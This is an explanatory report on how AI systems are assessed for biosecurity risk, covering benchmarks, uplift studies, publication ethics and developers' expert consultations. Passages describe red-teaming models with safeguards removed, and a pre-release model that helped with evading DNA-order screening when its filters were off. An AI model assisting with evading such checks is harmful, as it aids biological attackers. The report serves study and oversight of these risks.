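# Expert consultation and publication ethics in assessing AI biosecurity risks

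## What is an AI biosecurity assessment, and why can its results be dangerous?

An AI biosecurity assessment is a judgment about whether an AI system could help someone cause biological harm, for instance by making or spreading a dangerous pathogen. It consists of tests of the system and an argument about what the results mean outside the test. Biosecurity here means preventing deliberate harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes it from biosafety, which concerns accidents in legitimate research.

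AI companies, government institutes and specialist non-profits all run such assessments, often before a new model comes out, but they have no common standard. According to the same review, developers and policymakers still lack clear boundaries around the capabilities that create the greatest risk. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

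### Language models and biological AI models

AI biosecurity assessments cover two kinds of system. A general language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly from text and can discuss almost any topic. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, and predicts or designs biological molecules.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models may mainly lower the barriers to misuse, because they can supply knowledge and help non-experts with laboratory work. The main fear with biological AI models is that a skilled person might use one to design something more harmful than they could have made without it. The same ability is often both useful and dangerous. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, give the example of a model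 that designs antibodies against influenza, but that someone could also use to improve how a virus attaches to its host's cells.

Dangerous abilities also arise differently in biological AI models and language models. Hanke and colleagues point out that developers build many biological AI models for a single purpose, known from the start. EVEScape, for instance, exists to predict which viral mutations will escape the immune system. A language model's knowledge of weapons is a by-product of its general training, and its extent is uncertain until somebody tests the model. The developers differ too, with academics building most biological AI models. One count found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Fewer than 1.5% of biological AI models had any safeguard against misuse.

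Testing language models and specialist biological tools separately may no longer be enough. The biological tools are hard to use because a person has to pick the right one, prepare its inputs and interpret its output. AI agents, which are language models that can plan and operate other software, can increasingly do this for the user. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining agents with these tools may create capabilities that do not show when testers examine either one alone.

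### Threat models

The meaning of a test result depends on who is assumed to be misusing the system. A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI would help them. An earlier taxonomy from the Frontier Model Forum divides the path to a biological attack into six steps: having the idea, designing the agent, acquiring materials, building the weapon, releasing it, and amplifying its effects. A clear explanation of a standard laboratory method might matter a lot to a novice stuck at the building step but is no use to a state weapons programme.

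In many early tests, researchers skipped this work and asked whether a language model improved people's plans for an attack. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, call that question ambiguous and too narrow. An attacker with a good plan would still need equipment, time and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up at the bench. The question also makes little sense for a model that designs proteins and cannot discuss plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) likewise calls for more precise threat models, and for experiments with proper controls and realistic conditions. Without precise threat models, two teams can test the same model with different threats in mind and reach opposite conclusions, each correct for the threat that team considered.

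### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do that is relevant to biological harm, whether or not anyone would misuse the system. Three methods are most common.

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which AI systems are scored. It is easy to repeat and lets testers compare models, but it is the assessment method furthest from real-world conditions. Experts usually write the questions in technical language, and a novice might not know enough to ask them or to notice a wrong answer. Benchmarks also become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to identify which tasks still distinguish between models. Many no longer do, and recent gains are mostly on the hard tasks that researchers consider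 most relevant to actual risk. Written questions don't work for biological AI models, so testers need computational tasks instead. The biosecurity evaluation of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, used an existing benchmark of ordinary scientific performance.

In **red-teaming**, experts try to get harmful help from a system, changing their approach as they go. This can uncover problems that nobody thought to write a question about, and it tests the safeguards along with the model. The result depends heavily on the team. A novice might never have found the dangerous material that experts extract, or known what to do with it, and a more patient team might succeed where the experts failed.

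An **uplift study** compares how well people perform a task with and without AI help. In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio, a group that tests AI systems for biological risk, treats such studies as the strongest evidence available. In the largest one in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus. The AI group did not complete the core tasks significantly more often. However, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that novices were about four times as accurate with AI on work done entirely at a computer.

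Even the laboratory trial falls short of estimating risk. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results also date quickly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

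To get from any of these results to a probability of harm, an assessor would need to know how many people would try, whether AI removes the step that would otherwise have stopped them, and how often other defences would catch them. No capability evaluation measures those things. A low score is reassuring only if the testers' elicitation was good, meaning the prompting, tools or further training they used to bring out the model's full ability. A high score leaves open whether anyone could turn the ability into harm. Developers therefore tend to act on doubt. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections, it described them as "precautionary and provisional", as Ho and Berg (2025) recount in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

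### Which capabilities to test first

Nobody can test a model for every possible biological misuse. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) proposes an order of priority taken from a 2024 US government policy on laboratory research. The policy has two categories. Category 1 covers dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to do serious and broad harm. The nine outcomes it lists include making a toxin more potent and making a pathogen harder to detect. Category 2 covers pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

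For each outcome Pannu and colleagues name AI capabilities that could help bring it about. They want developers to assess all of them but to begin with Category 2, which comes down to four questions about pathogens with pandemic potential. Could the model help someone:

- make one spread more easily between people;
- make one cause worse disease;
- help one escape existing immunity;
- re-create, obtain or transfer one, including a pathogen that no longer circulates?

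The reason for this order is scale. A toxin, or a germ that does not pass from person to person, can kill many people, but it harms only those exposed to it, while a transmissible pathogen can keep spreading. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary biosafety practice does the reverse and focuses mostly on smaller, more common accidents. They also want tests to be based on capabilities rather than lists of named pathogens, because a list cannot include an organism that does not exist yet and may give its users a false sense of security. Most of the capabilities were still prospective when they wrote. Scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the examples, the design of viral variants that evade immunity.

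The reason to test before release is that the developer can still remove data, restrict access or hold the model back. Many academic developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and anyone can then copy and alter the model. In one case that the 2024 preprint describes, a group left viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and fungi among them) out of its training data as a precaution. Within a few weeks of release, other scientists had trained the model further on such viruses, so the precaution achieved little. Pannu and colleagues add that developers should decide in advance which scores trigger which actions. Hanke and colleagues, who include several of the same people, would review the riskiest biological AI models even earlier, before anyone trains them.

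### Information hazards and attention hazards

The tests produce knowledge, and some of it is dangerous. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. For example, a school newsletter that prints the correct code for the bicycle shed's lock makes the bicycles less safe.

An attention hazard is an information hazard that comes from drawing attention to a danger, even without giving technical detail. For example, a patient thief could search a library's public catalogue of forty thousand books and work out that one on the open shelves is worth a fortune. If a columnist writes a worried article asking why the library doesn't lock that book away, every fact in it may already be public, but the thief no longer has to search, which was most of the work. Bostrom argues that adversaries in general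 have countless ways to do harm, and that a public warning can save them the effort of finding a promising one.

Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. The stakes have grown in biology. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that security concern has increasingly shifted from biological materials towards biological information. Disputes over publishing hazardous biology papers predate current AI systems.

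### Why a finding of danger is harder to publish

A developer that wants to show its model cannot help with a dangerous task can describe its methods, how it tried to draw out the ability, and the model's poor scores. A reader with bad intentions would learn mainly that this model is not worth using. If the model does well, the details needed to persuade a sceptic are the same ones an attacker would want: which model it was, what the task was, how the testers drew out the ability and how good the help was.

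The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) reflects this asymmetry. Some of the experts it consulted want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. But when a model crosses a danger threshold, the brief accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. Gathering stronger evidence can also increase the danger. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) warns that demonstrating a biological threat in practice, when a theoretical account would do, can compound the information hazard.

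The public therefore gets the most detail about the tests that matter least. When a developer that usually publishes details stops doing so, the change also suggests that it found something concerning. Publishing a negative result can cause harm too. A list of the tasks a developer worried about can be an attention hazard, pointing malicious actors towards those tasks, and a reassuring score may be wrong if weak elicitation failed to show what the model can do.

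Dangerous results are easier to handle when they reveal a flaw that somebody can fix. In October 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the separate filters around the model switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the checks meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. Versions with the full safeguards always refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request even without the filters, and SecureBio disclosed the problem two weeks after the launch, when describing it could do little damage.

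### Why developers need outside experts

Part of the reason is that software engineers can score a multiple-choice test but often can't tell whether a fluent answer about a virus is correct or leaves out a crucial detail. Judging which steps stop would-be attackers requires knowledge of pathogens and past weapons programmes, and some of that knowledge is secret. In October 2024 the White House directed the US Department of Defense to advance classified evaluations for this purpose. Academics who build biological AI models know the biology, but Hanke and colleagues describe developers as being under pressure to publish quickly and having little capacity to assess risk.

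The other reason is financial, since a finding of danger can delay a launch or oblige the company that made it to pay for costly safeguards. Even honest staff may stop looking once they have a convenient answer. Outside testing is patchy. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 includes a simulated laboratory exercise run by an outside firm, Sequitur Research, as Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. But Hanke and colleagues found that developers of biological AI models who add safeguards generally have no external check on whether those safeguards work.

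Outside experts can be wrong too. Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but Hong and colleagues report that about 5% did.

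## What rules did biology already have for publishing dangerous findings?

Biology had very few rules about publication itself. By default, scientists published what they found, and most of the oversight that governments added later concerns which experiments get funded and how laboratories run them. In the United States, a 1985 presidential directive set the policy that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Germany's constitution protects freedom of research. A government that wanted to stop a paper could classify the work or apply export controls, but Lewis and colleagues note that critics consider both tools inappropriate for biology. In practice, authors and editors usually had to decide whether to publish, often after the manuscript was finished.

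### Mousepox, H5N1 and botulinum toxin H

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which raised concern that a similar change might let smallpox get past the human vaccine. The Australian government decided it was safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise do something similar to a contagious virus without realising what it could create. Debate about the paper began after it was published in full.

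Some critics thought the information could only endanger the public. Another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. Defenders replied that the paper had exposed the limits of relying on a vaccine and prompted work on smallpox drugs. Even if the result was predictable, and so of little use to a skilled attacker, a less skilled one might still have learned a lot from the paper.

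The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began in September 2011, when Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion by a different type of experiment. The US government had funded the work. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers and recommended against publishing them as submitted. Researchers halted such work under a moratorium while American and Dutch officials, the World Health Organization (WHO) and professional societies argued about what to do. The Dutch government tried to use export controls.

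The board then changed its position in March 2012, and *Nature* and *Science* published revised versions of the two papers that May and June. Opponents feared that the published sequences would make it much easier to create a damaging flu strain. Supporters answered that people monitoring wild bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. The natural virus was already alarming. WHO counted 860 confirmed human cases between 2003 and early 2018, 454 of them fatal. Lewis and colleagues regard the dispute as largely unresolved. By the time the board saw the papers, the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his in public. Lewis and colleagues warn that bad actors learn from a late public row like this one which approaches experts fear most.

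In 2013, researchers reported that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, and that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment was thought to exist. Withholding the sequence also meant that few other groups could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

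### What Lewis and colleagues recommend

Lewis and colleagues make three recommendations, the first of which is to anticipate the hazard before anyone does the work. They doubt that a list can separate risky biology from safe biology, so they offer rules of thumb. Information is more hazardous if it adds a lot to what is already available, if it supplies the hardest missing piece of a puzzle, or if it can make up for something an attacker lacks, such as money or skill. The hazard can also grow later, such as when a technique becomes cheap. When the degree of hazard is uncertain, they favour caution, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it.

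Lewis and colleagues would then weigh how much the information helps good and bad actors, which depends on who the bad actors are. A sophisticated state programme probably already knows an easily discovered fact, or will soon find it. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing the same fact could help many of them solve a problem they could not have solved alone. By this test, Lewis and colleagues lean towards at least limited disclosure of the botulinum sequence, because the worst case was a new weapon of terror and not a global catastrophe. They set a higher bar for the mousepox paper, since a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation. The comparison depends mostly on how bad each worst case would be, and they give no numerical estimate of how likely either was.

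Wanting to warn people about a danger does not always justify publishing it. Lewis and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that when countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that Western powers thought such weapons useful and started its own programme. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to do the same.

The remaining recommendation is to disclose information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. Between full publication and silence, scientists can check who is asking for the details, avoid pointing out how someone could misuse a discovery, or use specialist language that outsiders find hard to follow. The choice is awkward for H5N1 because Lewis and colleagues count nature as one of the "bad actors", and withholding the mutations hinders human attackers but also the people watching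 for a natural pandemic. Lewis and colleagues also concede that obscurity may not last as science becomes more accessible. Language models have already weakened the protection of jargon because they can explain a specialist paper to a novice.

### US oversight from 2004 to 2025

American policy mostly used the list-based approach that Lewis and colleagues distrust. In 2004 the National Research Council, an arm of the US national academies, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved extra scrutiny and called for a national advisory board. The government set up the NSABB the same year. The board could make recommendations but could not stop a journal from publishing.

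The first government-wide policy on dual-use research of concern came out in March 2012, the same week the board reversed itself on H5N1. It told federal agencies to identify such research among the projects they funded and to manage the risks. A companion policy, announced in the Federal Register (2014), gave review duties to the institutions that received the money. The institutional policy applied only when one of the seven kinds of experiment involved a listed pathogen or toxin. Mousepox was not on the list, so the policy would not have required review of the study that had started the argument.

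In 2017 the US government added guidance on reviewing work with potential pandemic pathogens before funding it. The American magazine Reason (2025) reports that a federal panel for vetting risky experiments only ever reviewed a handful of them and let almost all of those proceed unchanged.

The NSABB acknowledged that this patchwork of policies caught only a small fraction of the relevant work, and in 2023 it urged the government to widen the policies' scope and publish clearer, faster guidance. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) blame slow and opaque reviews for how little research went through the process. They also cite critics who attribute part of the problem to the board's failure to fill its original role. Their paper, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, proposes a disclosure procedure for the research organisation RAND.

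A 2024 policy was meant to fix this by merging the earlier policies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The two categories Pannu and colleagues used to rank AI capabilities come from the 2024 policy, which the government has since withdrawn.

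### The policy of July 2026

The current rules are in the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the United States Government (2026). It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this research by seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or re-creating an extinct one, combined with the potential for serious harm to society. The definition covers any biological agent, not just listed ones. A new independent body must review any project that might meet the definition before an agency can fund it. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

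The policy requires much less for publication. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks for them. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous work, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. The policy counts information hazards among the possible harms to society, and a project's risk plan can include warning a journal before the manuscript arrives. Research institutions are also told to avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the security of research, but the policy gives no test for identifying such information. The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied work.

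Purely computational research is "not prohibited" unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The exemption explicitly covers building models and software and using them to design new biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the designed agent. A university could therefore train a biological AI model, test whether it can design a more dangerous virus and publish the score without breaching the funding ban, but it could not use federal money to make a virus that met the definition. The policy encourages, but does not require, institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, and it does not address the separate laws on AI developers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House plans an interagency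 group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

Much of the system for carrying out the policy did not yet exist when it came out. The review body was due by mid-October 2026 and agencies' guidance by mid-November, while institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest federal funder of biomedical research, kept existing suspensions in place. Its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) makes lifting them conditional on both the guidance and the review body, and in September its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the pause.

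The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter regulation, thinks the policy is so uncertain in practice that it could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, who co-wrote the Lewis paper, believes the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are too broad and that stopping the work would hamper responses to future outbreaks. These critics fear that a definition without a list will restrict harmless work, although rules based on lists failed to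 stop the mousepox study.

### International guidance

Two international documents deal with publication more directly, though neither is binding. Researchers at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University drew up the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021) with the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. The guidelines contain ten principles that governments and institutions can build into their own codes. Under these principles, scientists should know the relevant laws, look for possible misuse at each stage of a project, and balance benefits against harms when they share their findings.

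WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) is longer and is also written for governments, funders, institutions and publishers. In it, WHO asks scientists to assess the risks and benefits of their work from the first idea to publication, and to reduce the risks they find. A scientist who ignores either document faces no penalty unless a government, funder or employer has adopted its terms. Fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research of concern, according to *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

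### What reaches the public without full review

Many biologists post their papers on bioRxiv, a preprint server, before peer review. According to Sharma and colleagues, bioRxiv's checks favour speed over a detailed assessment of risk, and authors can use preprint servers to bypass stricter journals. Journals have not always asked authors for much information either. One reporting checklist that journals piloted between 2017 and 2019 had a free-text box for describing any oversight, but no structure for explaining how authors had assessed the risk.

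To see what gets through, Sharma and colleagues collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. They narrowed these to 2,361 with a keyword search for dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. The criteria covered the categories in the 2024 US policy, and the researchers added five for technical details such as production methods. The model scored each preprint three times, and they flagged any that averaged 3 or more on any criterion.

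GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints. Of these, 114 met at least one criterion for dual-use research of concern and 142 met at least one for pandemic pathogens, with some overlap. The 23% rate applies only to papers that the keyword search picked out. If it held for the rest of the 2,361, about 550 preprints would qualify in total, or roughly 1% of the full collection.

A flag is also weak evidence of danger. One criterion is only whether a paper involves a pathogen with pandemic potential, and in an example in the model's instructions, a paper gets full marks because it is about H5N1. An ordinary public-health study of bird flu could therefore be flagged. The scoring was not very consistent between runs. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached the usual minimum for exploratory work, and none reached the standard for reliable conclusions. A second model gave the papers an average score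 of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the count probably depends a lot on which model scores the papers.

No experts checked the results on a large scale. The study could also have missed hazards, because the keyword search skips papers that use unexpected wording and the researchers did not examine methods sections and supplements, where the most sensitive details tend to be. Sharma and colleagues say that they measured what information is available and did not assess whether anyone could use it to cause harm. The study shows that work touching on the government's own categories of concern is routinely published openly, but it does not show how much of that work should have been withheld.

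Sharma and colleagues also released their prompts, scoring rules and annotated dataset so that others could check the work. Every abstract in the dataset was already public, but marking the ones that look dangerous creates an attention hazard. Better scoring would make the dataset more useful to a malicious reader.

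## How have AI developers consulted outside biosecurity experts?

AI developers have largely set their own terms for consulting biosecurity experts. The US policy of July 2026 barely covers purely computational work, so AI models, unlike risky laboratory experiments, don't need approval from an institutional review committee. The value of a consultation depends on which experts the developer asked, at what stage, and what access they had to the model. It also depends on whether their advice could change or stop the release, and how much of that advice people outside the company could read.

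### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its partner Isomorphic Labs, is an AI model that predicts the structures of proteins and how they interact with DNA, RNA and other molecules. Google DeepMind published an account of its biosecurity work on the day it announced the model, in May 2024. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, by Griffin, Howard and colleagues, traces that work back to 2020, when few people discussed AI and biosecurity together.

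Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team carried out an ethics and safety assessment with the AlphaFold researchers and outside experts. They identified possible benefits and harms and considered how likely and how large each one was. Throughout AlphaFold's development, the company consulted more than 50 experts about both benefits and risks, in fields ranging from virology and DNA synthesis to national security. Its internal Responsibility & Safety Council then reviewed the assessment and gave feedback on the release. The council had worked closely with the research teams since before the first AlphaFold release in 2021, so it knew the project well but was less independent as a reviewer.

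The case for releasing AlphaFold 3 relied heavily on Google DeepMind's comparison of the model with AI biology tools that were already available and with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 200,000 experimentally determined structures, some of them from viruses and other pathogens. Griffin and colleagues also stressed that AlphaFold predicts structures and cannot design a new protein. They concluded that the model was safe to release and brought no "material uplift" in risk compared with other readily available, state-of-the-art structure-prediction tools.

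This conclusion is only about added risk, so it would hold even if every such tool were dangerous, as long as AlphaFold 3 was not much worse than the rest. It is also in slight tension with the rest of the announcement, in which Griffin and colleagues call the model revolutionary and say it predicts complexes that had long been hard to model. They may well be right that these new abilities add little to the risk, since making a weapon takes much more than a predicted structure. But they published no results from the comparison, so outsiders cannot check it.

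Google DeepMind did add one precaution. It blocked a small number of viral protein sequences on AlphaFold Server, a free website that offered most of the model's abilities. Griffin and colleagues present the block as a trial of how to screen requests to more powerful future models. They do not link it to the experts' advice.

Griffin and colleagues do not report the experts' own views. They do not name the experts, give the number from each field or say whether any of them advised against release. It is also unclear whether the experts used the model or worked from a description of it, and whether the company paid them. The figure of 50 covers several versions of AlphaFold over several years, so anywhere from a handful to all 50 may have studied AlphaFold 3. The number is evidence that the company consulted a wide range of people, but not that they agreed with its conclusion.

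### Expert engagement and community consultation

In *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, Shiying. H and ptnhean (2025) collected 10 to 20 public biosecurity statements from developers of AI models and biological design tools, and sorted them by the actions each developer had taken. They distinguish expert engagement from community consultation, which means forums and discussions with potential users and other stakeholders. Expert engagement means involving specialists in biosafety, bioethics and AI in development and review, for instance through an advisory board or interviews.

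A virologist can judge whether a prediction would help someone make a virus more dangerous, while a biologist who studies malaria can tell the developer that a proposed filter would block ordinary research.

Shiying. H and ptnhean credit AlphaFold 3 with both expert engagement and community consultation, but the evidence for community consultation is thin. Their example is a Google DeepMind statement about engaging "more than 50 domain experts" and specialist third parties, which is expert engagement by their own definitions. Only the end of the statement, which mentions taking part in community-wide forums before the launch, fits community consultation. The bodies that Griffin and colleagues list, including the Frontier Model Forum, a planned forum on AI and biology, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, bring together developers, officials and specialists.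 Ordinary users are mentioned mainly as people who took a training course, and the company invited feedback on its filter only once the server was running. Scientists later disputed the limits on access to AlphaFold 3, the kind of complaint a developer can hear in advance by consulting users.

The repository is a first draft based on public documents. A developer gets credit for describing a consultation, regardless of how good the consultation was.

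OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by further training GPT-5.5, a general language model, to support research in biology, drug discovery and medicine. It is a useful comparison, although it does not meet this report's definition of a biological AI model. OpenAI published a model report, or system card, describing the model's tests and risks. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* report, industry experts helped design benchmarks and evaluate the model on them. The subjects included medicinal chemistry, quantitative biology and help with laboratory protocols.

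These experts helped OpenAI find out how good the model was at research. Their results matter for biosecurity too, because a model that can fix a failed experiment for a drug company might also fix one for an attacker. Google DeepMind asked its experts more broadly what good or harm might come from its model. Unlike Google DeepMind, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind-5.5 only to trusted organisations with strong security, so it mattered less whether experts were right about what the general public might do with it.

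### Anthropic's outside testers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names two outside evaluators that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. METR, which studies how capable AI systems are at long, difficult tasks, examined whether the model could speed up AI research, not biology, but its agreement shows the terms an outside evaluator can get. METR had 10 business days of access to the model and was not paid (METR, 2026). It wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

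Anthropic uses two thresholds for biology. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached only the lower threshold and reports that the results differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released to vetted users three weeks earlier.

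Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes how the company recruited specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence to red-team the model. They generally used an earlier version without the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests, and they could use web search and research tools. Ordinary customers get much less access. If the model had kept refusing, the experts would have learned more about its safeguards than its abilities. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic doubts that this affected its conclusions.

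Each expert developed a catastrophic scenario with the model and then rated the result. The scale for how much the model had helped ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median score was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields, and no expert gave the model a 4.

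Two of the three chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Anthropic reports this split but does not explain it. With only three chemists, the cause could be differences in their standards, the scenarios they chose or how they used the model. Skill in questioning the model mattered elsewhere in the testing, because the model tended to present optimistic plans and revise them only when challenged. Users who knew what to challenge caught more of its errors.

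Frontier Design Group ran a defensive exercise for Mythos 5.1. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher than the generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

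This result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's judgment that the model cannot replace scarce experts. But it is limited evidence, because only five teams took part, the plans existed only on paper, and a plant pathologist with a doctorate is not necessarily one of the world's leading specialists. The specialists also noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had missed. Anthropic based its judgment on the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch, and it acknowledged some uncertainty. It had already called its judgment on the earlier Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models.

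Outside organisations also built tests that Anthropic then used. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop two long virology tasks, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics worked on an RNA design challenge that compared the model with 57 human participants. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, so it usually controlled the settings and interpreted the scores. It also decides which tests to keep, and a developer with that control could drop a test because its results were inconvenient. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test of whether models can get around DNA-order screening, because it doubts that a good score means the designed DNA would work. Its reasoning is plausible, since by its own account the automatic grading can pass designs that would fail in practice and reject some that might succeed.

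### An outside review of the evidence

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an outside assessment of Anthropic's published evidence. The reviewers agree that the model probably does not reach the higher threshold, but they criticize how few people that conclusion depends on, possibly fewer than ten experts. They also suspect that the RNA challenge understated the model's ability because, by their estimate, the human participants had two to ten times as many resources as the model.

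The reviewers call it "highly concerning" that Anthropic did not ask third parties to assess the model's chemical and biological capabilities or check its claims about the higher threshold. Outside experts on the red-teaming panels and in Frontier Design Group's exercise did contribute ratings and results, but Anthropic wrote the assessment. No outside organisation examined the unpublished evidence and then published its own verdict on the biological risk. The reviewers want an assessor to have all the non-public data behind the decision and be able to ask follow-up questions.

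This would catch problems that a larger expert panel might miss. Thirty red-teamers could each rate their own session accurately without knowing whether the company had drawn a reasonable conclusion from all thirty sessions. The reviewers could not check this either, because they worked from Anthropic's account of the tests. Their agreement shows that Anthropic's conclusion follows from what it published, but not whether it left out anything important.

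### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes targeted red-teaming of the model's biology capabilities and mentions feedback on real use cases from nearly 200 early-access partners. By the repository's definitions, the partners' feedback is closer to community consultation. The number of partners is good evidence of how widely OpenAI tried the model out, but it offers very little evidence of how closely biosecurity experts examined it.

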